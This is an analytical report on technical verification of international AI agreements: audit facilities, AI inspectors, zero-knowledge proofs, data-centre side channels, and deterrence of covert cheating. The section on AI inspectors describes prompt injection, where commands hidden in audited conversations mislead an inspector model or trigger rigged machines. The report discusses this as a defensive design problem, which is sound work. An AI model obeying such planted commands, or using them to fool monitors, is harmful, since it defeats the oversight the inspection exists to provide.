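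The leakage budget should also depend on which secrets enter the facility. At 13.3 bits a week, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 billion years to leak. A 256-bit key is far more dangerous, especially if it unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights that spies have already stolen. The operator should therefore keep long-lived keys out of the facility and replace other keys regularly. If it changed a key every four weeks, the verifier would learn about 53 bits of each key, leaving 203, which is too many to guess. Erasing the verifier's machine after each group of audits would also help, because a slow leak requires somewhere to store the secret.

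A budget measured in bits does not fully capture the harm a leak can do. The verifier could rig its machine to fail if it found a reference to a particular weapons project. From a single failure, the verifier would then learn something that might otherwise have taken an intelligence service years to discover.

### AI inspectors

Replay can show which model produced an answer, but deciding whether the answer served a forbidden purpose takes judgement. A list of banned words would miss a scam written in polite business English and might flag a novel about terrorism. Cankaya proposes using AI models as inspectors, because they can read a conversation in context and screen far more records than people could. Nobody from the rival state would have to see the data.

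The existing examples are only partly relevant. Hausenloy and Li built an inspector from Anthropic's Claude model, but their demonstration used readings such as power and temperature to tell whether a machine was training a model or answering users. Anthropic's Clio system analyses how customers use Claude and gives staff only general summaries. It has found coordinated misuse, but Anthropic chose not to let its findings trigger penalties automatically. In another design, Agentic Witnessing, an AI auditor reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each reply reveals at most two bits.

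An AI inspector may mistake text in the data for instructions. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides a command in a document, such as one telling any inspector to treat the conversation as harmless. A dishonest operator could add such commands to its forbidden work, and could test them in advance if it had a copy of the inspector.

The verifier could exploit the same weakness. Anyone can use a public chatbot, so the verifier's agents could submit a request with a hidden command, note the time and later ask to audit the matching hash. The operator would then bring the command into the facility. The output would be too narrow for the inspector to send out a document, but the command could control when a rigged machine fails and what it looks for.

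Using a different inspector on each system would make it harder to fool them all, but honest inspectors would sometimes disagree. If they disagreed about 1 per cent of 10,000 weekly audits, they would block 100 verdicts, far more than the one fault tolerated in the example above. Using the same inspector everywhere would avoid this if every system ran it in exactly the same way, but then one hidden command could fool it on every system.

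A reasonable compromise is for the states to agree on several inspectors and run all of them on every system, which would report a problem if any inspector found one. Honest machines would still reach identical verdicts, and an attacker would have to fool every inspector, but there would be more false alarms. Rescreening old records with newer inspectors would also help, because an operator can test a hidden command only against inspectors that already exist.

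### Other ways to check secret data

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes three methods, and enclaves are a fourth. The four methods differ mainly in whose machine handles the readable data and what each side has to trust.

| Method | Who handles the readable data | What the operator has to trust | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several systems in a sealed facility | Both states' machines and a third party's | The comparison of verdicts and the facility's isolation | Its own controller |
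| Operator's computer in the verifier's enclosure | Operator's machine | That the enclosure contains no hidden sensors | That the computer gets no help from outside |
| Verifier's computer in the operator's enclosure | Verifier's machine | That the enclosure lets no secrets out | That the operator does not tamper with the computer |
| Enclave on a commercial chip | The chip inside a protected area | The chip's manufacturer | The chip's manufacturer |
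| Zero-knowledge proof | Operator's machine | The proof method and its software | The proof method and its software |

Putting the operator's computer in the verifier's enclosure keeps the weights off foreign processors. The verifier controls the walls so that nobody can send the computer the recorded answer when it should be calculating that answer itself. But the operator would have to search those walls for antennas, as Iraq had to search the relay stations.

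The reverse arrangement is closer to Cankaya's facility. The verifier can rely on its own computer for the result, and the operator controls everything around it. The verifier mainly worries that the operator might open the computer to alter it or learn how it screens data. With only one computer, there is no second result to compare, so the operator has to limit the output in some other way.

Using an enclave would avoid having to build a separate facility. The test of Google's Gemini model on confidential safety questions shows that this can work between organisations that partly trust each other. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing. They acknowledge that some of Google's software remained closed to inspection, which the evaluators accepted, because rewriting it would have taken too long. They also acknowledge that outsiders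 could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system, and that Google's own services signed and checked the attestations. Rival states would presumably not accept any of these gaps, even if enclaves were secure against an owner with physical access.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's machine would not handle the secret data. The operator would run the calculation and produce a mathematical proof that the approved model, whose weights match an earlier commitment, gave the recorded answer. Since no foreign machine would hold any secrets, deliberate faults in one could not leak them. Cankaya's second plan is to replace the facility with such proofs if they become practical.

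Producing the proofs is slow. A 2024 paper on a system called zkLLM reported that a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip. Creating the commitment took another 986 seconds, though an operator should be able to reuse it as long as the weights stay the same. Karvonen and colleagues also cite a more general system from 2025 that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

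Karvonen and colleagues interpret the 803 seconds as the time for one token, which means an answer of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, while Cankaya interprets it as the time for one pass over 2,048 tokens. Cankaya's interpretation makes more sense for an audit, because the answer already exists and the model can process it in a single pass.

On Cankaya's figures, one chip could produce about 108 proofs a day. A data centre with 200,000 chips could set aside 100, or 0.05 per cent, and produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all the proofs were valid, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rule being checked. Because this would take so few chips, even slow proofs may be practical for random audits.

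The estimate is less certain for the largest models. Cankaya assumes that proving time grows with the square root of a model's size, as it did in zkLLM's tests, so a model 100 times larger would take ten times as long. The same assurance would then need 1,000 chips. If proving time grew in proportion to size, the same assurance would need 10,000 chips, or 5 per cent of the data centre's total.

Proofs also have trouble with rounding, because they work with whole numbers while AI chips normally use rounded fractions. zkLLM converts the model to whole numbers, which barely affects the quality of its answers but means they will not always match the original model's exactly. Reproducing a chip's rounding inside a proof is still an open problem, and nobody has established how much it would slow the proof. An operator could avoid the mismatch by running its models in exact whole-number arithmetic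 from the start.

Most current methods hide a model's weights but reveal its architecture (how its parts fit together), which companies also regard as a trade secret. Researchers can hide the architecture of some image-recognition models, revealing only their approximate size, but a treaty would need a method that works for large language models.

A proof that the approved model wrote an answer also does not show that the answer was permitted. The operator would need a second proof that an agreed AI inspector had read the same conversation and found no violation. Because the operator would have to run the inspector to produce this proof, it could practise hiding forbidden work from the inspector beforehand.

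## Securing the building, the staff and the installation

The verifier can check only the traffic that its taps recorded, whether it relies on sealed computers or mathematical proofs. If a second cable bypasses the tap, the operator can send out the results of forbidden work while every hash still matches. Similarly, someone who carries a transmitter into the audit facility can bypass the splitters and data diodes on its official cables.

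Cankaya, in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, therefore relies on physical monitoring, which he compares to a border patrol, to force all traffic through the gateway. Doing without shared chips moves much of the security problem from the chips to the building. This is probably a good trade, since inspectors can see cables, doors and visitors but may be unable to see a trojan in a chip. But a building has many places to hide an optical fibre less than a millimetre thick, and its staff can take bribes.

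Cankaya wants constant monitoring of the outer perimeter, of everyone who enters and what they touch, and of the cables to the verifier's devices. Inspectors would check random samples of the splitters, sensors and seals, and confirm who made each device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds jointly monitored portals for all goods, citing the START nuclear treaty as a precedent. It rates these as highly feasible within two years and expects existing fences and cameras to be enough if both sides can monitor them. They may be enough to catch stolen AI chips, which inspectors can also count and identify individually, but a memory card is much easier to hide than a server.

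### From purchase to removal

Cankaya acknowledges that a complete design must secure every stage of the equipment's life and that his does not yet do so. The table applies measures from his draft and from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, along with some ordinary precautions, to a network tap supplied by the verifier.

| Stage | Who has access | What an attacker could do | What should reveal it |
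|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The verifier's suppliers, and any spies among them | Build hidden functions into every tap | An agreed design, joint oversight of assembly, scans, and dismantling of a random sample |
| Shipment | Carriers and customs officers | Swap a genuine tap for a rigged one | A second scan on arrival, compared with the first |
| Installation | Technicians from both states | Connect the wrong cable or add a second one | Both states trace every cable and send test traffic |
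| Power supply | The operator's electricians | Cut or disturb the supply | Missing or incorrect hashes |
| Maintenance | Visiting technicians and their escorts | Alter a part or leave a device behind | Camera footage, entry records and an inspection afterwards |
| Replacement | Whoever stores the spares | Stage a fault, then install a rigged spare | Random choice from spares under both states' seals |
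| Removal | Whoever takes the tap away | Carry out stored data or destroy evidence of tampering | Joint examination before the tap leaves |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that both states use the same simple, open design for the verification devices. Each state then has a reason to look for flaws, because any flaw it misses will also affect its own data centres. The operator can also limit what the devices receive from outside, so the verifier cannot easily order many of them to fail at once. A hidden timer in each device could still make them fail together, which is one reason to dismantle a sample.

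Cankaya lists installation and power supply among his open questions. The operator controls the electricity, so it can switch off the verifier's tap or disturb the supply to try to cause errors. A battery would keep the tap running through brief power cuts, but the operator would have to examine the battery too. The UN panel on Iraq was right to include power units in its specifications.

Sending a suspicious device to a laboratory raises the same conflict as the warhead instruments did, because the device may still hold the operator's secrets. Fibre splitters have no memory, so they can be sent without this risk. The two states could jointly destroy a hash processor's memory chips and send the rest, but a clever attacker who expected this would hide its alterations in those chips.

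### Seals, cameras and laboratory examination

In May 2026 Cankaya's institute, MIRI, published his survey of physical leakage paths, *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, based on three weeks' research. One idea in it is to embed a device's electronics in clear resin filled with reflective particles. The auditing body records the particles' positions, and inspectors later check that they have not changed. This reveals tampering after manufacture but not during it. Cankaya doubts that any seal will give full assurance against a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, so he also wants cameras, sensors or guards.

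Cameras can expose a site's layout and its guards' routines. After the weapons inspections in Iraq, an operator would probably object to any camera that sends pictures to the verifier. The states could treat footage like network traffic, storing it on site, sending out only hashes and viewing it together after an alarm.

MIRI describes several levels of hardware inspection. An inspector can test a shielded enclosure by switching on a radio source inside and measuring how much signal gets out. This test is quick enough to do for most of a data centre. Opening a server interrupts its work but can reveal an undeclared hard drive. X-rays can show whether a part differs from a known good one, and a published standard for SL5 already calls for such examinations.

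Dismantling a whole rack is the most thorough method and the most expensive. At MIRI's figure of $4 million per rack, destroying ten would cost $40 million. If the operator had altered 1 per cent of its racks, the ten would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including an altered one. It therefore makes more sense to destroy cheap parts that would make good hiding places.

Inspectors have almost unlimited time in a laboratory, but MIRI is unsure whether they would find the best-hidden devices. Sending a server to a rival's laboratory could also expose details of the chips and any model weights left in storage. The operator would want to remove the storage first, but the verifier would suspect that it contained the hidden device.

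### What inspectors could learn

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that inspectors could gather detailed information about a data centre's hardware and its vulnerabilities. Inspectors could also learn what kinds of security systems protect the site, which would help with a later break-in.

The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed states to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, shows how access rules can help. The treaty limited the resolution of sensors, and the observed state could examine the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carried only agreed sensors. The observed state could also supply the aircraft. In a data centre, inspectors could leave their phones outside and use only cameras and meters that both sides had examined. The operator could supply these instruments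 if the verifier could test them first.

These rules do not stop an experienced engineer from remembering what is in the room. Representatives of the host state have accompanied nuclear inspectors for decades, and escorts in a data centre could keep visitors on an agreed route and watch for planted devices. But an escort could also warn colleagues where the inspectors were heading, so the inspectors should choose which racks to inspect as late as possible. Teams from several countries are harder for an intelligence service to recruit as a group, but they expose the site to more governments.

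Automation reduces the number of visits. Cankaya wants to eliminate manual inspection wherever possible, and his radio and acoustic sensors would send the verifier only an alarm. People from both states would still have to check that the sensors worked as agreed.

The operator's own staff may also reveal cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that tampering often requires accomplices, any of whom might talk to a whistleblower programme or contradict the others in an interview. For example, someone has to lay a hidden cable and someone has to connect it. A state could reduce the risk of exposure by using a small group of carefully vetted people, and this safeguard will weaken if AI takes over more of the staff's work.

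### Leaks from the computing halls

MIRI's survey assumes that the operator is trying to communicate with its own servers without using the tapped cables. It also assumes that the operator may have hidden equipment inside the servers, but will use it only if it expects to escape detection. The table ranks the communication paths roughly, by the highest rates reported in the survey, which does not rank them itself.

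| Path | Highest reported rate, bits per second | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden optical fibre | As much as an ordinary network cable | Searches of walls, pipes and equipment |
| Sound through solid metal | 17 million | Air gaps between racks and vibration-absorbing mounts |
| Sound in cooling water | 4 million | A gap where the water falls through air |
| Power cables | At least a few million | Filters and added noise |
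| Sound in air | 800,000 | Metal panels, added noise and listening sensors |
| Electrical signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands (estimate) | Grounding the pipes and water |
| Radio | 300,000 | Metal enclosures and jamming |
| Magnetic fields | 100 | None in the computing halls |

The entry for fibre is inferred from its normal use. The experiments used different distances and equipment, so the order should not determine which defences come first. The radio figure comes from ordinary memory chips, and a purpose-built transmitter could probably do much better. If time is short, MIRI would start with radio and power cables, because these can leak data even without hidden hardware.

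People can carry more data out of the building than most of these paths can. Someone who took out a one-terabyte drive every day would move an average of 93 million bits per second, so searches at the door matter as much as shielding.

MIRI aims to keep hidden communication with each rack or group of racks below about ten kilobits (10,000 bits) per second, because stopping every leak would cost far more. At five kilobits per second, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at eight bits each would take about three and a half years to leak. That rate is also far too slow for groups of servers to secretly train a model together.

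The limit is less reassuring for text, because at 16 to 32 bits per token, five kilobits per second could carry 13 to 27 million tokens a day. MIRI's example encloses eight racks, or 576 chips, which can produce thousands of times more text than that. The limit would badly restrict a secret chatbot service, but a secret research project could run on most of the chips and send out only its conclusions. MIRI considers such rates "borderline useless" for secretly running models across several groups of servers, especially if the verifier also wipes the servers' memory periodically. That seems too optimistic if one group of servers can do all the work.

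### Shielding, filters and jamming

The most data that a path can carry is

*C* = *B* × log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *C* is in bits per second, *B* is the width of the frequency range in hertz, and *S* and *N* are the power of the signal and of the noise. Shielding reduces *S*, and jamming increases *N*. To limit a range one gigahertz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the noise must be about 1.4 million times as powerful as the signal.

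In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds the eight racks, and metal sheets separate them from each other. Cables, cooling water and air enter through channels with at least two right-angled bends. Jammers inside produce radio noise that the operator cannot predict, and the enclosure keeps this noise from disturbing equipment outside. A plate of tempered glass under each rack would shatter if someone drilled up from a tunnel.

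The jammer's noise could also hide a forbidden signal from the verifier's own sensors. MIRI suggests that the jammer either pause without warning so that the sensor can detect any signal, or send the sensor an exact record of the noise to subtract. The second method has reduced ordinary radios' own noise by a factor of about 8,000.

Power cables are harder to protect, because a filter has to let the electricity through and usually lets slow signals through too. MIRI calculates that the 64 power cables of the eight racks could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second even with high-grade filters. It expects added noise to cut this to tens of bits per second for each cable, or about 600 to 6,000 in total, so the power cables alone could use up much of the permitted leakage.

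Declared optical cables also need protection. The verifier can fit them with light converters like the one the operator uses for the hashes. This is cheap for servers that answer users. For the largest training runs, each enclosure would need hundreds of converters. These would cost several per cent of the price of the servers, well above Cankaya's ideal of 1 per cent for the whole system.

Assuming mass production, MIRI estimates that the parts for one enclosure would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or roughly 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the cost of the eight racks. Guards and inspections would cost extra. Nobody has yet tested the whole combination, and MIRI expects states to want a prototype that specialists have tried to defeat.

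The defences also add foreign devices to the halls. A radio sensor that can detect cheating may also pick up signals that reveal secrets, which is a good reason to let it send out only an alarm. A rigged jammer could transmit encrypted stolen data disguised as noise. The operator cannot help choose the noise in advance, because the operator could then cancel it out. One possible solution is for the jammer to commit to the random number that generates its noise and reveal the number later, so that the operator can check a recording of the noise against it.

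MIRI also suggests keeping the sensors' full sensitivity secret, so that a cheater never knows what is safe to try. This would probably deter some cheating, but it conflicts with the operator's need to know what every foreign device can do. The states could agree on a maximum sensitivity, but that would tell a cheater which signals were too weak for the sensors to detect.

### Stricter protection for the audit facility

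In the audit facility, the roles are reversed, and the operator tries to stop the verifier's machines from sending out the operator's secrets. Limits on leaks have to be much stricter there than in the computing halls, as magnetic fields illustrate. MIRI cites an experiment that sent 40 bits per second through a metal cage over a distance of 1.5 metres. The survey ignores this path in the halls because it is so slow, but at that rate a 256-bit encryption key could leak in under seven seconds. A thicker metal wall may not help much, since very slow magnetic signals can pass through it.

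The operator has the advantage of owning the building. A secret signal is useless without a receiver, and the verifier would have to get one past the operator's guards. In the computing halls, the operator can put its own receivers almost anywhere outside the enclosures. The audit facility should therefore be well away from the verifier's other devices, including the radio sensors in the halls.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes surrounding the verifier's computers with an "outer room" that the operator controls. The operator would block radio signals, search people for storage devices as they leave and make sure the screens show only what they should. Bribery could still defeat these measures, but operators already accept that risk when they keep secrets in their own data centres.

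Strict protection for about three racks is also affordable. At $4 million each, the racks would cost $12 million. Even if shielding and guarding doubled that cost, the extra $12 million would be only about 0.1 per cent of the cost of the racks in a data centre with 200,000 of the same chips.

### Existing standards for secure rooms

Governments already build rooms to keep spies from seeing or overhearing secrets. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) covers rooms for especially sensitive intelligence, known as SCIFs. According to a briefing from the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), the ICD 705 specifications protect classified information from unauthorised access and let all 17 parts of the US intelligence community accept one another's rooms. TEMPEST is the code name for work on stray signals that reveal data. Another briefing (SAME, 2026)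 lists TEMPEST measures similar to MIRI's, including radio shielding, grounding, power filters and breaks in anything that conducts electricity.

The US National Security Agency's shielding specification, NSA 94-106, requires builders to treat every door, duct, pipe and cable opening, while ICD 705 is less specific, according to In Compliance's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. MIRI reports that some enclosures designed for NSA 94-106 weaken radio signals by a factor of ten billion, but it does not propose them for computing halls, because AI racks need large openings for air, power and optical cables.

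| | ICD 705 | TEMPEST and NSA 94-106 | MIRI's enclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep outsiders away from classified information | Keep stray signals from revealing secrets | Keep the operator from bypassing the taps |
| Is the owner a suspect? | No | No | Yes |
| Cost | Varies with the site and its risks | High for specialised parts, such as hand-assembled filters | Estimated at 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the racks, for parts |
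| Speed | A separate security plan and approval for each site | Slow to expand, because filters are mostly made to order | Meant for rapid mass production, but untested |

An audit facility could borrow much from the existing standards, because it is small and its owner wants to keep secrets from getting out. *ICS 705-1*, a standard under ICD 705, requires a construction security plan for every project. SAME lists a risk assessment and rules for buying, shipping and storing materials among the contents of such a plan. Someone could also tamper with verification equipment while it is being bought, shipped or stored. The plan would need a second part for the verifier, which must make sure the operator does not tamper with its computers.

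Using these standards for thousands of racks would be much harder. Cankaya considers TEMPEST-grade rooms inadequate for mass deployment because they aim for almost no leakage and rely on specialised products made in small numbers. DAVIS Construction's *ICD 705 RF Shielding Requirements* (2025) advises clients to hire experienced contractors and plan early to avoid delays and unnecessary costs. The company builds such rooms and so has an interest in giving this advice, but a verification system due within weeks or months would leave little time for such planning.

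Rival states would also need new rules for foreigners, because an audit facility would have to admit a rival's inspectors and house its computers. Version 1.5.1 of the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* revised a chapter on spaces for foreign staff inside American secure rooms, but those staff come from allied countries.

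## Deterrence, false alarms and attribution

A determined rival state would probably get past some of these walls, filters and guards. Designers can accept this if the state fears exposure more than it values the gains. Aumann and Lindell (2010) gave cryptographers a precise model of such an attacker in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, and Cankaya has since applied their model to AI verification.

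### The covert adversary

Cryptographers had mostly considered two kinds of dishonest party. One follows the agreed procedure but studies every message for secrets, and the other may do anything. Defences against the second kind were stronger but slower. A covert adversary is a third kind, which will do anything that works if it expects to escape detection. Aumann and Lindell thought this described many companies and governments, which cannot rely on each other's honesty but would suffer from public exposure.

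A defence against a covert adversary needs only to expose each attempt at cheating with at least an agreed probability, called the deterrence factor. In one of Aumann and Lindell's procedures, two parties calculate a result from private data. One party encrypts several copies of the program. The other picks one copy to use and opens the rest to check them, much as a host could dismantle most copies of a warhead instrument. With matching protection for the private data, the procedure exposes a cheat half the time with three copies and about 90 per cent of the time with ten. A comparable procedure against an attacker that did not mind exposure needed at least 680 copies, though researchers suspected that 160 would be enough.

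In *From Passive to Covert Security at Low Cost*, Damgård, Geisler and Nielsen (2009) found a similar tradeoff for groups in which most members are honest. A procedure that catches a cheat one time in four takes only about twice as much work as one that assumes everyone will follow the rules.

Cankaya draws the same conclusion for data centres. An attacker that does not mind exposure can try every method as often as it likes, but a covert attacker has to stay hidden every time. Each extra check therefore adds to the covert attacker's risk, even if the check misses most attempts.

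### The odds needed to deter

In Cankaya's version of the rule, cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

If a state that got caught would lose 20 times what it hoped to gain, the chance of detection has to exceed 5 per cent to deter it.

Applied this way, the rule lets the cheater keep its gain even after detection. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, assume that a cheater gains only if nobody notices. In simplified notation, their condition is

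*p* > *G* / (*G* + *L*)

where *p* is the chance of detection, *G* is the gain from successful cheating and *L* is the loss from getting caught. If *L* is 20 times *G*, the threshold is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent, so the difference hardly matters.

Whether a caught cheater keeps its gain matters much more when penalties are small. If the penalty is half the gain, a 67 per cent chance of detection deters a cheater that would forfeit its gain, but even certain detection does not deter one that would keep it. Aumann and Lindell compare the second case to letting a bank robber keep the money after an arrest. Stolen model weights are an example of the second case, because no penalty can ensure that the thief has deleted every copy.

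### States that the odds would not deter

If the penalty for cheating is the collapse of the agreement, it is unlikely to deter a state that has already decided to leave. Such a state may save its biggest theft or its forbidden training run for the final weeks. Detection could still warn the other side, but only if it came early. Daley points out that a system that discovers a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

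Other states may expect to go unpunished even if they are caught. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) cites Iran as a case in which nuclear inspections could identify non-compliance, but the consequences took decades. If only one detected violation in four leads to a penalty, the chance of detection needed for deterrence in the example above rises from 5 to 20 per cent.

Plans for AI agreements are vague about penalties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce such agreements, stops at detection and does not specify what response would deter cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists options that include sanctions, export controls, breaking the same rule in return, and cyber or military attacks. All of these would also hurt the state that imposed them, so a cheater might not believe the threat. Daley suggests milder steps, such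 as closer inspection or a suspension of market access. These threats are easier to believe, but smaller penalties deter only if cheaters are more likely to be caught. If the penalty is only twice what the cheater gains, the chance of detection has to exceed 50 per cent.

Deterrence is also weak against a valuable theft that only has to succeed once. Most forbidden work has to continue for weeks, so the risk of detection accumulates. If the chance of detection is 1 per cent a day, it reaches 63 per cent over 100 days. Stealing an encryption key may take only a moment, so the thief runs the 1 per cent risk once. A government might also believe that a rival's weights would give it a lasting lead, and then no realistic penalty would be 20 times the gain. Operators should therefore rely on isolation to protect weights and keys, with deterrence as a supplement.

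Deterrence depends on how likely the cheater thinks detection is. A state that has rehearsed an attack on a replica may wrongly think discovery unlikely, as did the American officials who apparently approved the hidden antennas in Iraq.

### How many audits deterrence takes

The formula for finding altered chips in a random sample also works for records. If a fraction *p* of the operator's records are false, *n* random audits all miss the cheating with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

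1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.1 per cent of records are false, this formula gives the 96 per cent chance mentioned earlier for 3,200 audits. Cankaya and colleagues use the same example. The total number of records is not part of the formula, so 3,200 audits work equally well for a small data centre and a huge one.

The same formula shows how much work the covert model saves.

| Share of records that are false | Audits for a 5 per cent chance of detection | Audits for a 95 per cent chance |
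|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 6 | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 52 | 2,995 |
| 0.01 per cent | 513 | 29,956 |

If the penalty were 20 times as large as the cheater's gain, slightly more audits than the number in the middle column would be enough to deter cheating. A cautious verifier would still want many more, because its estimate of the gain could easily be wrong.

Sampling works against sustained cheating, but not against a single serious act. If only one of 100 million records is false, auditing 3,200 of them gives about a 1 in 31,000 chance of finding it.

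The formula also depends on three conditions. The choice has to be random, because an operator that can predict or influence it can keep its false records out of the sample. The records have to be complete, because even a larger sample will not find results that leave through an untapped cable or work done in an undeclared data centre. Finally, the test has to detect the violations in the sample. If it detects only one in ten, the 96 per cent in Cankaya and colleagues' example falls to 27 per cent.

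Rescreening old records with better software can partly make up for a poor test, but the threat of being caught later may not deter leaders as much if they expect to be out of office by then.

### Alarms without a violation

Aumann and Lindell require that a procedure almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a party caught cheating could blame a technical anomaly. A mathematical procedure can meet this requirement, but a building full of machines will produce some false alarms.

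Suppose the verifier runs 10,000 audits a day and one in 100,000 produces a harmless mismatch. It will then get about 36 false alarms a year, or three a month, even if nobody cheats.

Random hardware faults would probably cause only a few false alarms. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites two studies of memory errors, one that found up to one error per billion device-hours and another that found up to 30. At the higher rate, an audit that used 100 devices for an hour would have a memory error about once in 330,000 audits. Software bugs, incomplete records and AI inspectors that misclassify unusual conversations seem likelier causes, and they could easily push the false alarm rate above one in 100,000.

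Repeating a failed audit removes most random errors made during the audit itself. If each run fails independently once in 100,000 times, two runs in a row will both fail once in ten billion times. But repetition does not help if the error occurred when the operator's server first produced the answer. The record then contains a wrong result, and every correct replay will disagree with it.

These false alarms matter more when the cheating is on a small scale. An operator that falsified one record in a thousand would cause about ten extra alarms a day, far too many to be chance. One that falsified one in a million would add fewer than four a year. Only about one alarm in 11 would then be genuine, and the yearly total would stay within its normal range.

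### How an attacker could use the doubt

The simplest trick is to pass off cheating as a malfunction. An operator asked for an incriminating record could claim that a disk had failed, or that messages had been lost on the way to the verifier. Asharov and Orlandi describe the equivalent in cryptography, where a cheating party that foresees an incriminating question stops responding, leaving the other side with suspicions but no proof to show a judge. Cankaya's rule that a missing record counts as a failed audit removes the incentive to fake a malfunction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests making non-cooperation a violation in itself, and notes that it is already treated as a sign of guilt in nuclear non-proliferation. Under such rules, an honest operator would need several copies of its records in case a disk really did fail.

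An attacker could also provoke alarms to discredit the agreement. A few dozen extra alarms a year might lead the verifier to accuse an honest operator or to ignore alarms altogether. Cankaya cites the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence. Domestic opponents of the agreement could also exploit the uncertainty. During the nuclear test-ban debates, scientists knew that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity would muffle its seismic signal. Both sides had real science to cite, but according to Daley, opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made this look easiest, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to carry out.

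The third possibility is that an outside state could frame another by altering software on an operator's server so that the server did forbidden work or recorded false results. The audit would correctly find a violation, but the verifier would blame the wrong government. A verifier could also invent a violation. Asharov and Orlandi explain that in the basic covert model, outsiders cannot tell whether one party cheated or the other forged the evidence.

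Their remedy is a certificate built from messages that the cheater has signed. Anyone can check it, nobody can forge one against an honest party, and it reveals nothing about the accuser's private data. It also strengthens deterrence, because public disgrace harms the cheater more than one rival's disapproval. If public proof raised the loss from four times the gain from cheating to 20 times, the detection probability needed to deter cheating would fall from 20 per cent to 4.8 per cent under their condition.

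An AI agreement could use signed hashes in a similar way, but a signature only shows which key someone used, and an intruder may have stolen that key. The evidence also consists of the operator's secrets, so the states could not simply publish it.

### From an alarm to a cause

Cankaya wants the two states to test the system before relying on it, to learn how often harmless mismatches occur and why. They could then set a sensible limit on mismatches. If harmless ones happen independently at an average rate of three a month, an honest operator will have ten or more in a month only about once in 75 years. An operator whose cheating doubled the average to six would have about a 65 per cent chance of reaching ten in at least one month of a year. But the operator has a reason to cause extra faults during the tests, because a high measured rate would let it cheat more later without exceeding the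 limit. The states should therefore also run tests on equipment that the operator does not control.

States also need to agree on what happens after an alarm. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes five responses of increasing severity. The table shows how each might apply to a mismatch, with examples and risks.

| Response | Example | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | The operator explains the mismatch and supplies maintenance logs | The operator invents a fault |
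| Focused investigation | The audit facility checks more records from the same server | The verifier stages an alarm to bring chosen data into the facility |
| More intrusive checks | Inspectors open the server | The verifier stages an alarm to see inside |
| Temporary pause | The operator stops the affected servers | A saboteur stops a data centre by provoking alarms |
| Partial penalty | The operator's state loses a benefit of the agreement | An outsider frames an honest operator |

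The early steps should disclose very little, because the procedure can itself be used to steal secrets or cause disruption. The later steps may also be difficult to carry out. Ansari considers ordinary physical inspection ready for use. But the strictest level of auditing includes short-notice visits and destructive tests to uncover active deception, and the researchers who defined it call it "not yet technically and organizationally feasible."

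If the operator rigged its own machine in the audit facility so that it never confirmed a violation, the third party's system would help investigators decide which machine was wrong. But it would not show whether the operator, a faulty part or an intruder had caused the disagreement.

Preserved evidence makes excuses harder to believe. Aumann and Lindell suggest that each party save its inputs, its random numbers and every incoming message to disk before it replies, so that a machine that crashes can restart where it stopped. They would find it highly suspicious if a crash also destroyed the disk at the critical moment. In a data centre, the operator could keep the suspect server, its settings and its logs on site under both states' seals until the investigation ended.

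Even when a violation is confirmed, it may not be clear who ordered it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that cloud companies and governments have a duty to report violations on their own machines or in their territory, since they should notice them before a foreign verifier does. A report would point to the customer or company it named. If a company or government failed to report a violation, that would suggest it was complicit. This inference seems reasonable for a large training run, but unfair to a government that had failed to notice a skilled intruder.

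Cankaya says the procedure must end by attributing each anomaly to error or malice. Some cases will probably remain unresolved, so the agreement should also specify what happens then. His design doesn't specify what an investigation should involve, because that is partly a political question. Daley likewise doubts that technology can settle who should judge ambiguous evidence.

### How the chemical weapons treaty handles suspicion

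Measurement can resolve some ambiguities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how the INF Treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors could look for a physical difference. An unexplained mismatch in an AI audit is harder to resolve because the dispute is about its cause.

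Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out a procedure for suspicions of this kind. A member can ask another for clarification through the treaty organisation's Executive Council, and the other must reply within ten days. A member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another member state without first proving its case, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The council can stop an abusive demand, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

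No state had ever used this right, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), probably because demanding an inspection amounts to a public accusation and would embarrass the accuser if inspectors found nothing. An AI verifier with three unexplained alarms a month could not treat each one as a diplomatic crisis.

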